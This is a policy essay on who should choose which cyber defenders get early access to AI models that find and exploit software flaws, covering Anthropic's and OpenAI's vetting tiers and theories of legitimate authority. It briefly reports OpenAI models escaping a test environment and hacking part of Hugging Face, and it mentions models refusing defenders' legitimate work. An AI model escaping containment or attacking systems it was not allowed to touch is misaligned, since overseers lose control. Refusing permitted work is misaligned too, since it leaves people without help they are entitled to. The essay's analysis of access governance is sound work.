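# Who should decide which cyber defenders get early access to advanced AI

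## What is being allocated, and how the choice became contested

In 2026, AI developers began giving chosen organisations early, and in some cases exclusive, access to models that can find and exploit software flaws. The developers call these organisations defenders. Defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses while most attackers still work with poorer tools, so both access and the power to grant it are valuable. AI companies held most of that power until June 2026, when the US government began to take a larger share.

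Early access can mean using a model before its general release. Anthropic gave selected companies its Claude Mythos Preview in April, and *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had no plan to make the model generally available. Early access can also mean using a less restricted version of a model that the public already has. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can examine compiled programs without their source code. The special version may also be more capable. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) cited OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats the company's general flagship on most security tasks even when the flagship does not refuse. Defenders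 without early access may therefore have only a weaker model that also refuses some of their legitimate work.

### Why one model serves attack and defence

Suppose a mail server copies each incoming message into a block of memory with room for 1,000 characters and never checks the length. A message of 1,200 characters spills into the neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one can plant the sender's own instructions there. To find this flaw, a model has to read the code, notice the missing check and work out which message would trigger the spill. This work is the same whether someone wants to break into the server or repair it. The repair is a line of code that checks the length. But the person making it usually also wants to see the triggering message, which is the attack itself, because a working trigger proves that the flaw is real and shows how urgent the repair is.

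These capabilities are called dual-use because they serve both attack and defence. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gave the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user could be a programmer about to fix the code or an intruder who has stolen it. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said that banks, utilities and hospitals can use such a model to find and patch vulnerabilities in their software, while attackers can use it to freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals.

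A developer cannot easily remove the skills that help attackers while keeping those that help defenders. Anthropic's account of its programme, *Project Glasswing*, attributes Mythos Preview's strength in security to its general skill with code, since a model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find its flaws. According to the company, the model found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) within a few weeks. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

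The two uses are not perfectly balanced, however. When OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models in June, it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the strongest was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In tests on two browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one unaided. By November, though, OpenAI was advertising that GPT-6 had written exploits (working attack methods) for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Writing an exploit is only one stage of an intrusion, but it is the stage that used to require rare skill.

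### What a head start does to everyone else

Finding a software flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. When a browser maker uses an early model to find a flaw and ships a new version, every user who updates is safer, whether or not they had early access to the model. Much of the benefit of early access spreads through such updates. OpenAI counted at least 81 previously unknown flaws that GPT-6 had found in Firefox, all of which have since been patched.

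But a patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and see which lines changed. A capable model makes this comparison quicker. Once the patch is out, people who have not installed it are in more danger than before. A hospital that has to test each update against its medical equipment can remain in that position for some time.

The companies chosen for early access will never examine some systems, such as a custom program built for a city government or the connection between a small utility's office network and its pumps. Patches from Microsoft or Apple won't fix flaws in these systems. The flaws will stay undiscovered until either the owner or an attacker gets a model good enough to find them.

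*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint OpenAI published in October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced offensive capability becomes widely available. More than 100 companies had used much the same phrase in an open letter in August, according to *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI and Microsoft, which sell the tools that such a surge would require, but the reasoning does not depend on their good faith. OpenAI had already predicted in February that many developers would soon offer models with strong security skills, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If that is right, a defender that gets access six months late may receive nothing that its attackers do not already have.

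### Who counts as a defender

A defender is a person or organisation that uses cyber capability to protect systems it owns, maintains or has authorisation to test. Defining defenders by how they use the capability, rather than by type of organisation, makes selection difficult because a selecting body has to admit organisations, and quite different ones can make a good claim.

Software vendors have the most direct claim to early access. Only Microsoft can repair Windows, and a single fix can protect every customer who installs it. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software, the freely shared code inside most commercial products, have the same power over their own projects. But they may have no employer to vouch for them and no company account to apply from, and some work under pseudonyms.

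A hospital can repair very little of the software it runs, so its claim to early access rests on what happens to patients if an attack succeeds. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that federal agencies should help to obtain security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. A rural hospital could use such a model to look for badly configured machines on its own network, but it could not rewrite the code in an infusion pump, and it may have nobody on duty to read the results. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI conceded that many organisations have no round-the-clock security team. Such a hospital might gain more from its suppliers' access than from its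 own, provided that someone has selected those suppliers for access.

Penetration testers are harder to classify. Organisations pay them to break in and report how they did it, so a tester's session with a model can look exactly like an attacker's. The tester has a contract, but the model has no access to it. Independent researchers often have no contract at all. They examine products without being asked by the makers, who are frequently glad of the work afterwards. OpenAI counts researchers among the people it wants to reach, although its description of defenders, "those responsible for keeping systems, data, and users safe", fits a hospital's security staff better than an independent researcher, who is responsible for none of the three.

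Giving one security company early access can help protect many customers at once. Security companies also have money at stake. After the news in March that Mythos existed, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and several other security firms fell by between 5% and 11%, as investors worried that AI would undercut their products. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Anthropic's launch partners in April. Early access helps such companies protect both their customers and their own business, so rivals outside the programme have reason to resent it.

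Military cyber units are the last hard case. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that a US Army task force has mapped out a "Cyber Protection Team" made up entirely of agents. A unit that guards its own networks is a defender by any definition, but armed forces also break into other people's networks, sometimes under the same command. Unlike a hospital, a military unit that finds a flaw in widely used software has a motive to keep the flaw secret and use it.

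### The parts of the decision

The eligibility decision is the decision to admit, rank, refuse or remove a party that seeks early access. It involves several choices, beginning with which categories of party qualify. Anthropic extended Mythos Preview to organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". OpenAI reserved its GPT-5.5-Cyber preview for defenders responsible for securing critical infrastructure, as Neowin reported. These criteria are worded similarly but favour different organisations. A browser maker meets Anthropic's criterion and a water company does not, although the water company has the better case under OpenAI's.

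Ranking determines who comes first within a category and who gets the stronger version. CISA, the agency that defends US civilian government networks, got full access to Mythos Preview about two months after Anthropic's corporate partners, judging by the date in DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. No ranking is neutral, because the order depends on the selecting body's priorities. A body that wants to fix the most flaws will start with vendors and maintainers, while one that fears misuse most will prefer large firms with legal departments. Rural hospitals will rank low in either case.

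The next step is to verify applicants' identity and purpose. Checking identity is fairly routine, and OpenAI uses the kind of "know your customer" checks that banks run on new clients. Purpose is much harder to check because it can change after admission, so developers keep monitoring how approved users behave.

The conditions of use can matter as much as who is admitted. OpenAI forbids its approved users to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. It may also limit arrangements under which it keeps no record of a customer's activity. In late October the company told members of Daybreak Blue, its service for finding and patching flaws, that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had set their accounts not to share it. Some members objected that their work would train products that competed with their own. OpenAI's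 safety lead, Fouad Matin, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. Security professionals could reasonably have stayed out because of the original terms.

Defenders are often refused access without an explicit decision. OpenAI's February programme offered its most permissive models by invitation only, so a researcher who was never invited had nothing to appeal. Removal, by contrast, affects people who already depend on the model. OpenAI's systems can flag suspicious activity and trigger a review of the whole account, which should concern penetration testers more than banks.

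Different bodies can make different parts of the decision. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models", and developers then "collaborate" with the government to select the "trusted partners" who receive them early. The order never defines a trusted partner, as an analysis on the legal site Just Security pointed out. Accounts of the GPT-5.6 preview differ on the government's role in choosing partners. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which sounds like notification. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relayed a report that the administration would approve customers case by case, which amounts to a veto.

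OpenAI has argued that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend on objective, increasingly automated criteria. Such criteria would make decisions in individual cases less arbitrary, but whoever writes them would still decide which categories of defenders qualify.

### The bodies that could decide

AI developers already select defenders through trusted access programmes, which vet applicants and give approved ones a more capable or less restricted model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing are the best known. In September, Flynn (2026) announced Google's limited-access scheme for governments and partners in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

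Government security agencies such as CISA and the NSA are another candidate. They have threat information that companies lack, and they can act with public authority. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so its interest in software flaws is not purely defensive.

A legislature could take the decision away from both of them by tying access to a published list. The obvious basis for the list is critical infrastructure, the legal term for systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health, such as power grids, water supply, payment systems and hospitals. Governments may apply the label to a whole sector, which can include thousands of organisations of every size, or to particular operators, who then usually take on legal duties.

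Industry bodies could nominate their own members. The main type is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which firms in one sector, such as banking or health care, exchange warnings about attacks. An ISAC knows its sector well, but it knows its members best, and small organisations often do not join.

The remaining candidate is the computer emergency response team (CERT or CSIRT). Carnegie Mellon University set up the first one in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled a large part of the early internet. CERTs now serve countries, sectors and single organisations. They help victims of attacks, and many also coordinate repairs, so they already decide every week who learns of a flaw before the public does. After a researcher reports a flaw, the CERT privately alerts the makers of every affected product, and all of them agree on a date for making it public.

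### From February to December 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, and Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The summer dates that follow come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the press reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release. The administration reportedly completed its framework for such releases in early August, but it had still not published the text on 13 October, the date of *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).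 On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, initially for a limited number of customers. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under a separate, nonbinding safety accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

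## What gives a body the right to decide

AI developers can choose who gets advanced models early because they run the computers the models need, and the US government can intervene because it can restrict exports. That explains their power, but a party they turn away may still ask why it should accept the decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* describes political power as the ability to get people to do what one wants through threats and offers, whatever they think of it. Legitimate authority, in its fuller sense, gives people a duty to comply. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) also distinguishes having the right to rule from seeming to have it. A survey could show whether people believe an institution has that right, but it is a moral question whether the institution does.

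Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. People disagree about what justice requires, so if everyone supported only institutions they considered fully just, no institution would have enough support to work. People can therefore have a reason to comply with a legitimate body's decisions even when they think those decisions are wrong, much as a club member has a reason to follow a rule they would have voted against. A security company denied early access may have this kind of reason to accept the decision, or it may accept only because it has no way to challenge it.

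### Consent, votes and law

Consent is the simplest source of such a reason. Companies that apply to a trusted access programme agree to its terms, including the developer's right to remove them. But consent carries little weight when refusing would be too damaging. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about weak states, which have little real choice but to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). A security firm is in much the same position if its rivals already have the model. The people with the most to lose, such as a hospital's patients, never see the terms, so they have not consented to them.

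On the democratic theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, an elected assembly has authority, within limits, even without everyone's agreement, because it treats every citizen as an equal in making the law. This favours a legislature over the other candidates, and favours a government agency only as far as the law guides the agency's choices. Buchanan and Keohane call the difficulty "bureaucratic discretion", meaning that the public's influence becomes merely nominal as the chain of delegation lengthens. For example, voters elected the president who signed Executive Order 14409, but the order doesn't define "trusted partners". Neither the election nor the order guides an official choosing between a water utility and a security company.

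Legality is easy to confuse with democratic authorisation. Some lawyers hold that an international institution is legitimate if states created it by the proper procedures. Buchanan and Keohane reply that many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on. That objection doesn't apply to an American agency acting under American law, but domestic legality also proves less than it seems to. A company usually breaks no law by choosing its customers badly, and a vague enough statute allows many bad choices.

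### Expertise and good results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished between input legitimacy, where people accept decisions because they had a say in them, and output legitimacy, where they accept decisions because those decisions solve problems. A list of eligible operators that a legislature has debated and passed would have strong input legitimacy. The case for letting the NSA or an AI developer decide rests mostly on output legitimacy, since both know more than legislators about what the models can do.

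Output is hard to measure here, though. A utility that suffers a break-in after failing to get access will rarely know whether the model would have found the flaw in time. People outside the process may have little to judge except the process itself. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* calls the quality of the process between input and output "throughput" legitimacy. This includes how well the process works, who answers for it, how open it is, and whether it includes and consults the interests concerned. Schmidt's *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) holds that throughput is indispensable but can't replace input or output. An elected government therefore still needs to select openly, and a developer that handles applications well still lacks a mandate.

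Raz makes a more ambitious argument from good results in *The Problem of Authority*, which asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority earns its position by serving the people who follow it. Under its central test, the "normal justification thesis", one person has authority over another if the second will probably act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by relying on their own judgement.

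A captain entering an unfamiliar harbour already has a reason not to run aground, and the harbour pilot knows where the sandbanks are, so the captain does better by following the pilot. The captain should also stop weighing up each turn independently, because that would bring back the mistakes that the pilot's knowledge was supposed to prevent. Raz's "pre-emption thesis" generalises this second step by holding that a directive replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz also requires that getting the right answer be more important than deciding for oneself, which rules out, for instance, letting an expert choose one's spouse.

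Raz's test works best when a government directs a developer. Anthropic already has a reason not to arm attackers. If the NSA knows that an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service, Anthropic will do better by following the NSA's refusal than by trusting its own checks. This gives the agency authority where its information is better, but not over whether a rural hospital should come before a bank, because that doesn't depend on secret information.

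Raz explains why people should follow instructions, but a refusal of access is not an instruction to the people it affects most. His theory therefore fits the hospital's position badly. The hospital doesn't get the model, but nobody is directing it to do anything.

Raz's critics doubt the argument even for instructions. Himma puts the obvious objection in the title of *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A skilled investor might manage a neighbour's savings far better than the neighbour does, but has no right to give orders about them. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the test also fails to capture what makes democratic authority legitimate. These objections still allow experts a large role. An agency that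 can recognise a hostile applicant should have a strong say in whether that applicant gets access, but its knowledge doesn't entitle it to rank honest applicants.

### Fair procedure when people disagree about priorities

Health systems have faced the ranking problem for decades. Some countries set up national commissions to write principles for rationing care, but *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) reports the criticism that these principles were too general and unclear to use. Reasonable people disagree about how much priority the worst off should get and whether benefits to many can outweigh a larger benefit to a few. Selecting cyber defenders raises the same disagreement, since a browser maker can protect millions of people a little, while a hospital with early access might protect a few hundred from a disaster.

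Daniels proposed agreeing on a fair process instead. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for it. The publicity condition requires decision makers to publish the grounds for their decisions. Daniels had argued that "there must be no secrets where justice is involved". The reasons must also be relevant, meaning that people who want terms they can justify to one another would accept them as bearing on the decision. People must be able to appeal, so that new evidence or arguments can change the result. Finally, the enforcement condition requires some assurance that the other three are met. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* notes that this can come from voluntary or public regulation of the process.

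The framework suits AI companies better than most theories of legitimacy because Daniels meant it for private insurers as well as public agencies. Its publicity condition is difficult to apply to cyber defence, since attackers could use a published list of refused hospitals to choose targets. But a selecting body could publish its criteria and privately tell each refused applicant why it was refused.

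Institutions find these conditions hard to meet. *Communication of bed allocation decisions in a critical care unit* cites two earlier studies of intensive care units that found shortcomings in publicity and appeals. Relevance is also difficult, because the people deciding may mistake their own customs for what any reasonable person would accept, as happened in Seattle in the early 1960s.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

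In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, devised a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so that a machine could repeatedly clean the blood of someone with permanent kidney failure. The dialysis centre that opened in January 1962 had three machines and room for about nine patients, according to *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010). The doctors didn't want to choose among the medically suitable patients and thought the community should take part in the choice. The county medical society appointed seven unpaid volunteers: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

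Alexander (1962) described their work in *Life* magazine. The members kept their own names secret and considered patients by number. They weighed age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education and occupation. In the meeting that Alexander reconstructed from members' memories, they had two places for five candidates. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. The members chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children, and turned down a chemist, an accountant and a housewife who could not afford to move to Seattle. Alexander suggested that candidates had the best chance if they had many children and no money, and fell ill when few others were dying of the same disease.

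The committee had some strengths. A recognised body had appointed it, and its members had no obvious financial stake. When the lawyer asked what they should do if a rich person offered to finance the whole programme in return for one patient's place, the others refused to consider such an offer.

The committee did badly, however, by the four conditions of accountability for reasonableness. It had met for more than a year before *Life* made it national news. In a 1965 television documentary that Sanford describes, a patient recalled that two or three others had been turned down when he was accepted, and he did not know why. On relevance, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier wrote in a 1967 law review article that the members measured worth by a "middle-class suburban value system". The Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death* reported that later scrutiny found middle-aged, middle-class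 white men had the best chance. John Darrah, the minister, told the paper that the members were never conscious of these biases, but that a committee with that membership would naturally lean that way.

The nearest thing to an appeal came in 1963, when an Asian-American man who had been rejected as too old arrived at a meeting with his lawyer. The members were so shaken that they bent the rules and admitted him. Other rejected patients did not have a lawyer with them. There were also few standards that an appeal could have enforced. Alexander wrote that the members had no moral or ethical guidelines except their own consciences.

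The rules on who could apply probably excluded more people than the committee's deliberations did, though the deliberations are better known. On medical advice, the committee barred children and anyone over 45. It also barred people from outside Washington State, reasoning that the state's taxpayers had paid for the research. By Alexander's account, these rules improved the odds for those still eligible from one in 50 to about one in four. The University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* gives an estimate by Christopher Blagg, a former director of the centre, that the committee accepted 60 of the 80 medically suitable patients put before it between 1962 and 1967. Anyone checking whether a trusted access programme is fair should look at its eligibility rules before its individual refusals.

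A South African dialysis programme shows that a selecting body can refuse people and still meet most of the conditions. According to *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness*, the programme, in the Western Cape, could not afford to keep patients on dialysis for life, so it gave priority to those likely to do well after a transplant. Patients, lawyers, ethicists and laypeople helped write the guidelines, and the provincial government adopted the policy. The public could see the method, and patients who were refused treatment could appeal against how the committee had applied it.

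Seattle rationed dialysis because it had only three machines, whereas a developer can serve many more customers and limits access to a model largely because some might misuse it. An applicant's trustworthiness is therefore relevant, as churchgoing was not. An applicant's ability to protect others is also relevant. Draft US guidance from 2009 on rationing ventilators in a pandemic, which Sanford discusses, rejected judgements of a person's overall worth to society. It treated priority for essential health workers, who could go on to save more lives, as a separate and "highly controversial" idea that would need good evidence. The case for putting Microsoft ahead of a hospital rests on the same reasoning, so it should need good evidence too. Whoever makes that choice should show that the vendors it favours fix the flaws they find, and do so quickly.

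### Does owning the model settle the matter?

AI developers can answer more simply that they own the models. Owners normally decide who may use their property without holding a vote or hearing appeals. The developer also paid to train the model and will take much of the blame if a customer misuses it. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a similar position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that a medical researcher who invents a drug and sells it only on the researcher's own terms makes no one worse off, because without the researcher there would be no drug. Buchanan and Keohane also offer some support by warning against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must do something merely because it has the resources and nobody else is doing it.

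The reply is that an owner's choices also govern the affairs of people who have no practical alternative to dealing with that owner. Nozick accepted that someone who owns the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever they like. English common law required innkeepers and carriers to take any traveller who could pay, unless they had a good reason to refuse. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court allowed Illinois to cap the prices of Chicago's grain elevators, which were private property but which the farmers of the West depended on to reach their markets.

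A developer that gives some defenders early access is somewhere between the researcher and the owner of the waterhole. Unlike the researcher, who leaves untreated patients no worse off than before, the developer can leave those without early access worse off, because attackers can learn from the patches that early users publish. But several companies sell models with strong security skills, so a hospital that one developer refuses can try another. The hospital is most dependent when one model is far ahead, or when every developer uses the same criteria.

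Ownership seems to give a developer the right to withhold a model from everyone and to refuse applicants it has reason to think are dangerous. It gives other people much less reason to accept the developer's ranking of honest defenders. An applicant can bargain with the developer, but the applicant's patients or customers bear much of the risk and have no part in the bargain. Still, the public's dependence on these decisions doesn't show that the government should make them. Illinois left grain elevators privately owned but limited what their owners could do. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to admit defenders on published terms and to refuse them only for reasons it can justify.

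### People who never chose the selecting body

A clinic in Nairobi that runs Windows has the same software flaws as one in Ohio. Its patients did not vote for the US president, and they have no contract with Anthropic. If the body that selects defenders neglects them, American voters may not notice.

Buchanan and Keohane think this is a general failing of democracies, whose governments answer to their own citizens and tend to disregard everyone else. Calling for more accountability doesn't solve it. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A worldwide vote isn't possible because there is no global political community to hold one, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto.

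Their alternative, the "Complex Standard", has three parts. First, democratic states that respect rights should continue to consent to the institution. Second, the institution should avoid serious injustice, do more good than any feasible alternative, and keep to its own stated aims and procedures. Third, it should release enough information for outsiders to check whether it meets these tests and to challenge its goals and whom it answers to. Buchanan and Keohane weigh the tests in the second part together, so an institution that does poorly on one may still be legitimate.

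Buchanan and Keohane designed the standard for bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the part about state consent doesn't fit a private company well. The rest applies more easily, including the requirements to keep to stated aims and to share information. They cite research showing that in the 1990s the IMF strayed from its aims by relaxing its lending rules for countries with powerful patrons. A selecting body would fail in the same way if it promised to put critical infrastructure first and then favoured its largest customers. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, so that buyers are entitled to assume the worst. They allow exceptions to openness, and details of an unpatched flaw would surely be one, but it is much harder to justify keeping the criteria for choosing defenders secret.

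Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. The Nairobi clinic could have a reason to accept a selection made in Washington or San Francisco if it protected the clinic better than the alternatives. But the selecting body would have to count the clinic's safety among its aims and let outsiders check that it did. Buchanan and Keohane want journalists, researchers and campaign groups to have enough information to object on other people's behalf, and legislatures to be able to impose penalties. They don't ask for everyone affected to take part in judging an institution.

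### Five questions to put to any selecting body

Each source of legitimacy leaves a gap that another has to fill, and a body with a strong claim to one part of the eligibility decision may have a weak claim to the rest. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Who authorised it? The answer might be a legislature, a body's own members, or nobody. It also matters whether they authorised it to choose among defenders or only gave it a broader mission that it has stretched to cover the choice.
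2. What does it know? Knowing what a model can do is different from knowing who is planning attacks, and neither reveals which small utility has nobody to read the results.
3. What does it stand to gain? A company may gain customers, an intelligence agency may prefer that some flaws stay open, and officials may have friends to reward.
4. What reasons must it publish? A body that explains itself voluntarily can stop when the explanation becomes embarrassing.
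5. Who can reverse it? An appeal needs someone with the power to change the result, and it has to finish while early access is still worth having.

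## The case for letting AI developers choose

AI developers already decide who gets early access, so the case for letting them choose can be judged partly on their record. A developer can admit a defender within days and cut off one that misuses the model. But it also sells products to the organisations it is assessing and competes with some of them.

### How Anthropic selects

Anthropic picked the first members of Project Glasswing itself. On 7 April it named 11 outside launch partners: the technology giants Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. It also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations. Many partners had already been using the model, Mythos Preview, for several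 weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water, health care, communications and hardware organisations, which the first group had barely covered. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the selection by the damage an attack on each member's code could do. For most members, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company that writes software for thousands of hospitals might meet a threshold that high, but a single hospital would not.

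Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access to the model, because anyone who breaks into a member's account gets access too.

By then the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. It also reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had found in a previous version. Anthropic had clearly chosen organisations that could use the model, but it is impossible to say whether a different 50 would have done better. The 10,000 figure also counts flaws found rather than fixed, and Anthropic itself said that people could not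 check, report and repair them fast enough.

In October Anthropic moved to an open application process with three tiers. According to its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants sign in to a portal and apply as an individual or an organisation. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work, confirm that their accounts have certain protections, and accept the terms.

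The middle tier, for penetration testers, requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Applicants can check these published rules before applying, and the rules go well beyond what Anthropic published in April. They also exclude firms less than a year old whose testers are good but have no such credential.

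The top tier covers testing systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. New applicants must show they are authorised to test such systems and explain what they cannot do with the tier below. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough on its own. Existing Glasswing members, however, moved into this tier without new approval for current models, so Anthropic's private choices in the spring still affect who holds its highest level of access.

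### How OpenAI selects

OpenAI began relying on applications at an earlier stage. The first question on the form, *Request Daybreak Access*, is whether the applicant is a government entity or works on behalf of one. Applicants must answer every question and agree to answer more, including after they get access. Individuals must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI then weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying OpenAI's products does not guarantee approval.

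The company reorganised the programme as Daybreak in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been complaining that the leading models often refused their requests. Daybreak Blue relaxed the safeguards on general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red added models trained specifically for security work.

Blue and Red access differed greatly for some tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2% for Blue members, so Blue access barely helped researchers doing that kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members could use, completed 95%.

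The tiers now look like this:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | High-risk testing of critical systems |
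| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations (a few individuals have it by exception) | Penetration testing and exploit work, with specialised models |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | The same work, with OpenAI's strongest security model |

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, it added another round of selection on top of Red. According to Johnson, the release came with extra identity and account checks, and the model contacts OpenAI more often when a user asks for something risky. OpenAI says its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for anyone with only Blue access. Independent researchers can apply only for Blue, so they get relaxed safeguards only on older models such as GPT-6 Sol.

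In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported that OpenAI planned a separate route into the program for federal, state and local bodies, from national security agencies to public health systems. Extra contract terms limit these bodies to lawful, authorised defensive work that supports an approved government mission.

### What a developer can do that other bodies can't

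The best argument for letting developers choose is that they can correct a bad admission. A penetration tester's requests can look just like an intruder's, so even a careful initial check will let some of the wrong people in. Monitoring users and restricting their access afterwards therefore matters more than the check. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain data about their use, and its staff review automated warnings. If they find abuse, they can narrow or withdraw access. An agency or legislature that admitted the wrong applicant would have to ask the developer to do this.

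Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. If a legislature spent a year debating which defenders were eligible, the head start could easily be over before it finished. Application schemes can be quick too. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier in two days and on those from penetration testers in two weeks, though it admits that it is currently missing the two-week target because of high demand.

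A third advantage is that developers know their own models. OpenAI could design its tiers because it had measured what each version would and wouldn't do. But this knowledge is imperfect. Over the summer, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI code. Johnson reports that OpenAI then used a simulation of the incident to train GPT-6 Cyber to be better at leaving alone systems a user had told it not to touch. Only OpenAI could have made that change, although an outside body could have demanded it before release.

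Finally, developers have to answer for misuse, which should make them careful, but this incentive is weaker because they can pass some of the cost on to customers. OpenAI's terms for trusted access require a customer to cover OpenAI's losses if the customer breaks the rules and a third party brings a claim. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, and the only exception is for government bodies that the law forbids to make such a promise. The clause gives customers a strong reason to follow the rules, but it also reduces what OpenAI's own mistakes in selection cost it, at least when the customer can pay. A big bank can accept unlimited liability, but a two-person testing firm or a charity might sensibly decide not to apply.

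Most of these advantages concern how much of a model's capability to release and when to cut someone off. They are much weaker reasons for letting a developer decide whether a water company gets access before a browser maker, which requires some view of which defenders matter most.

### A method for choosing

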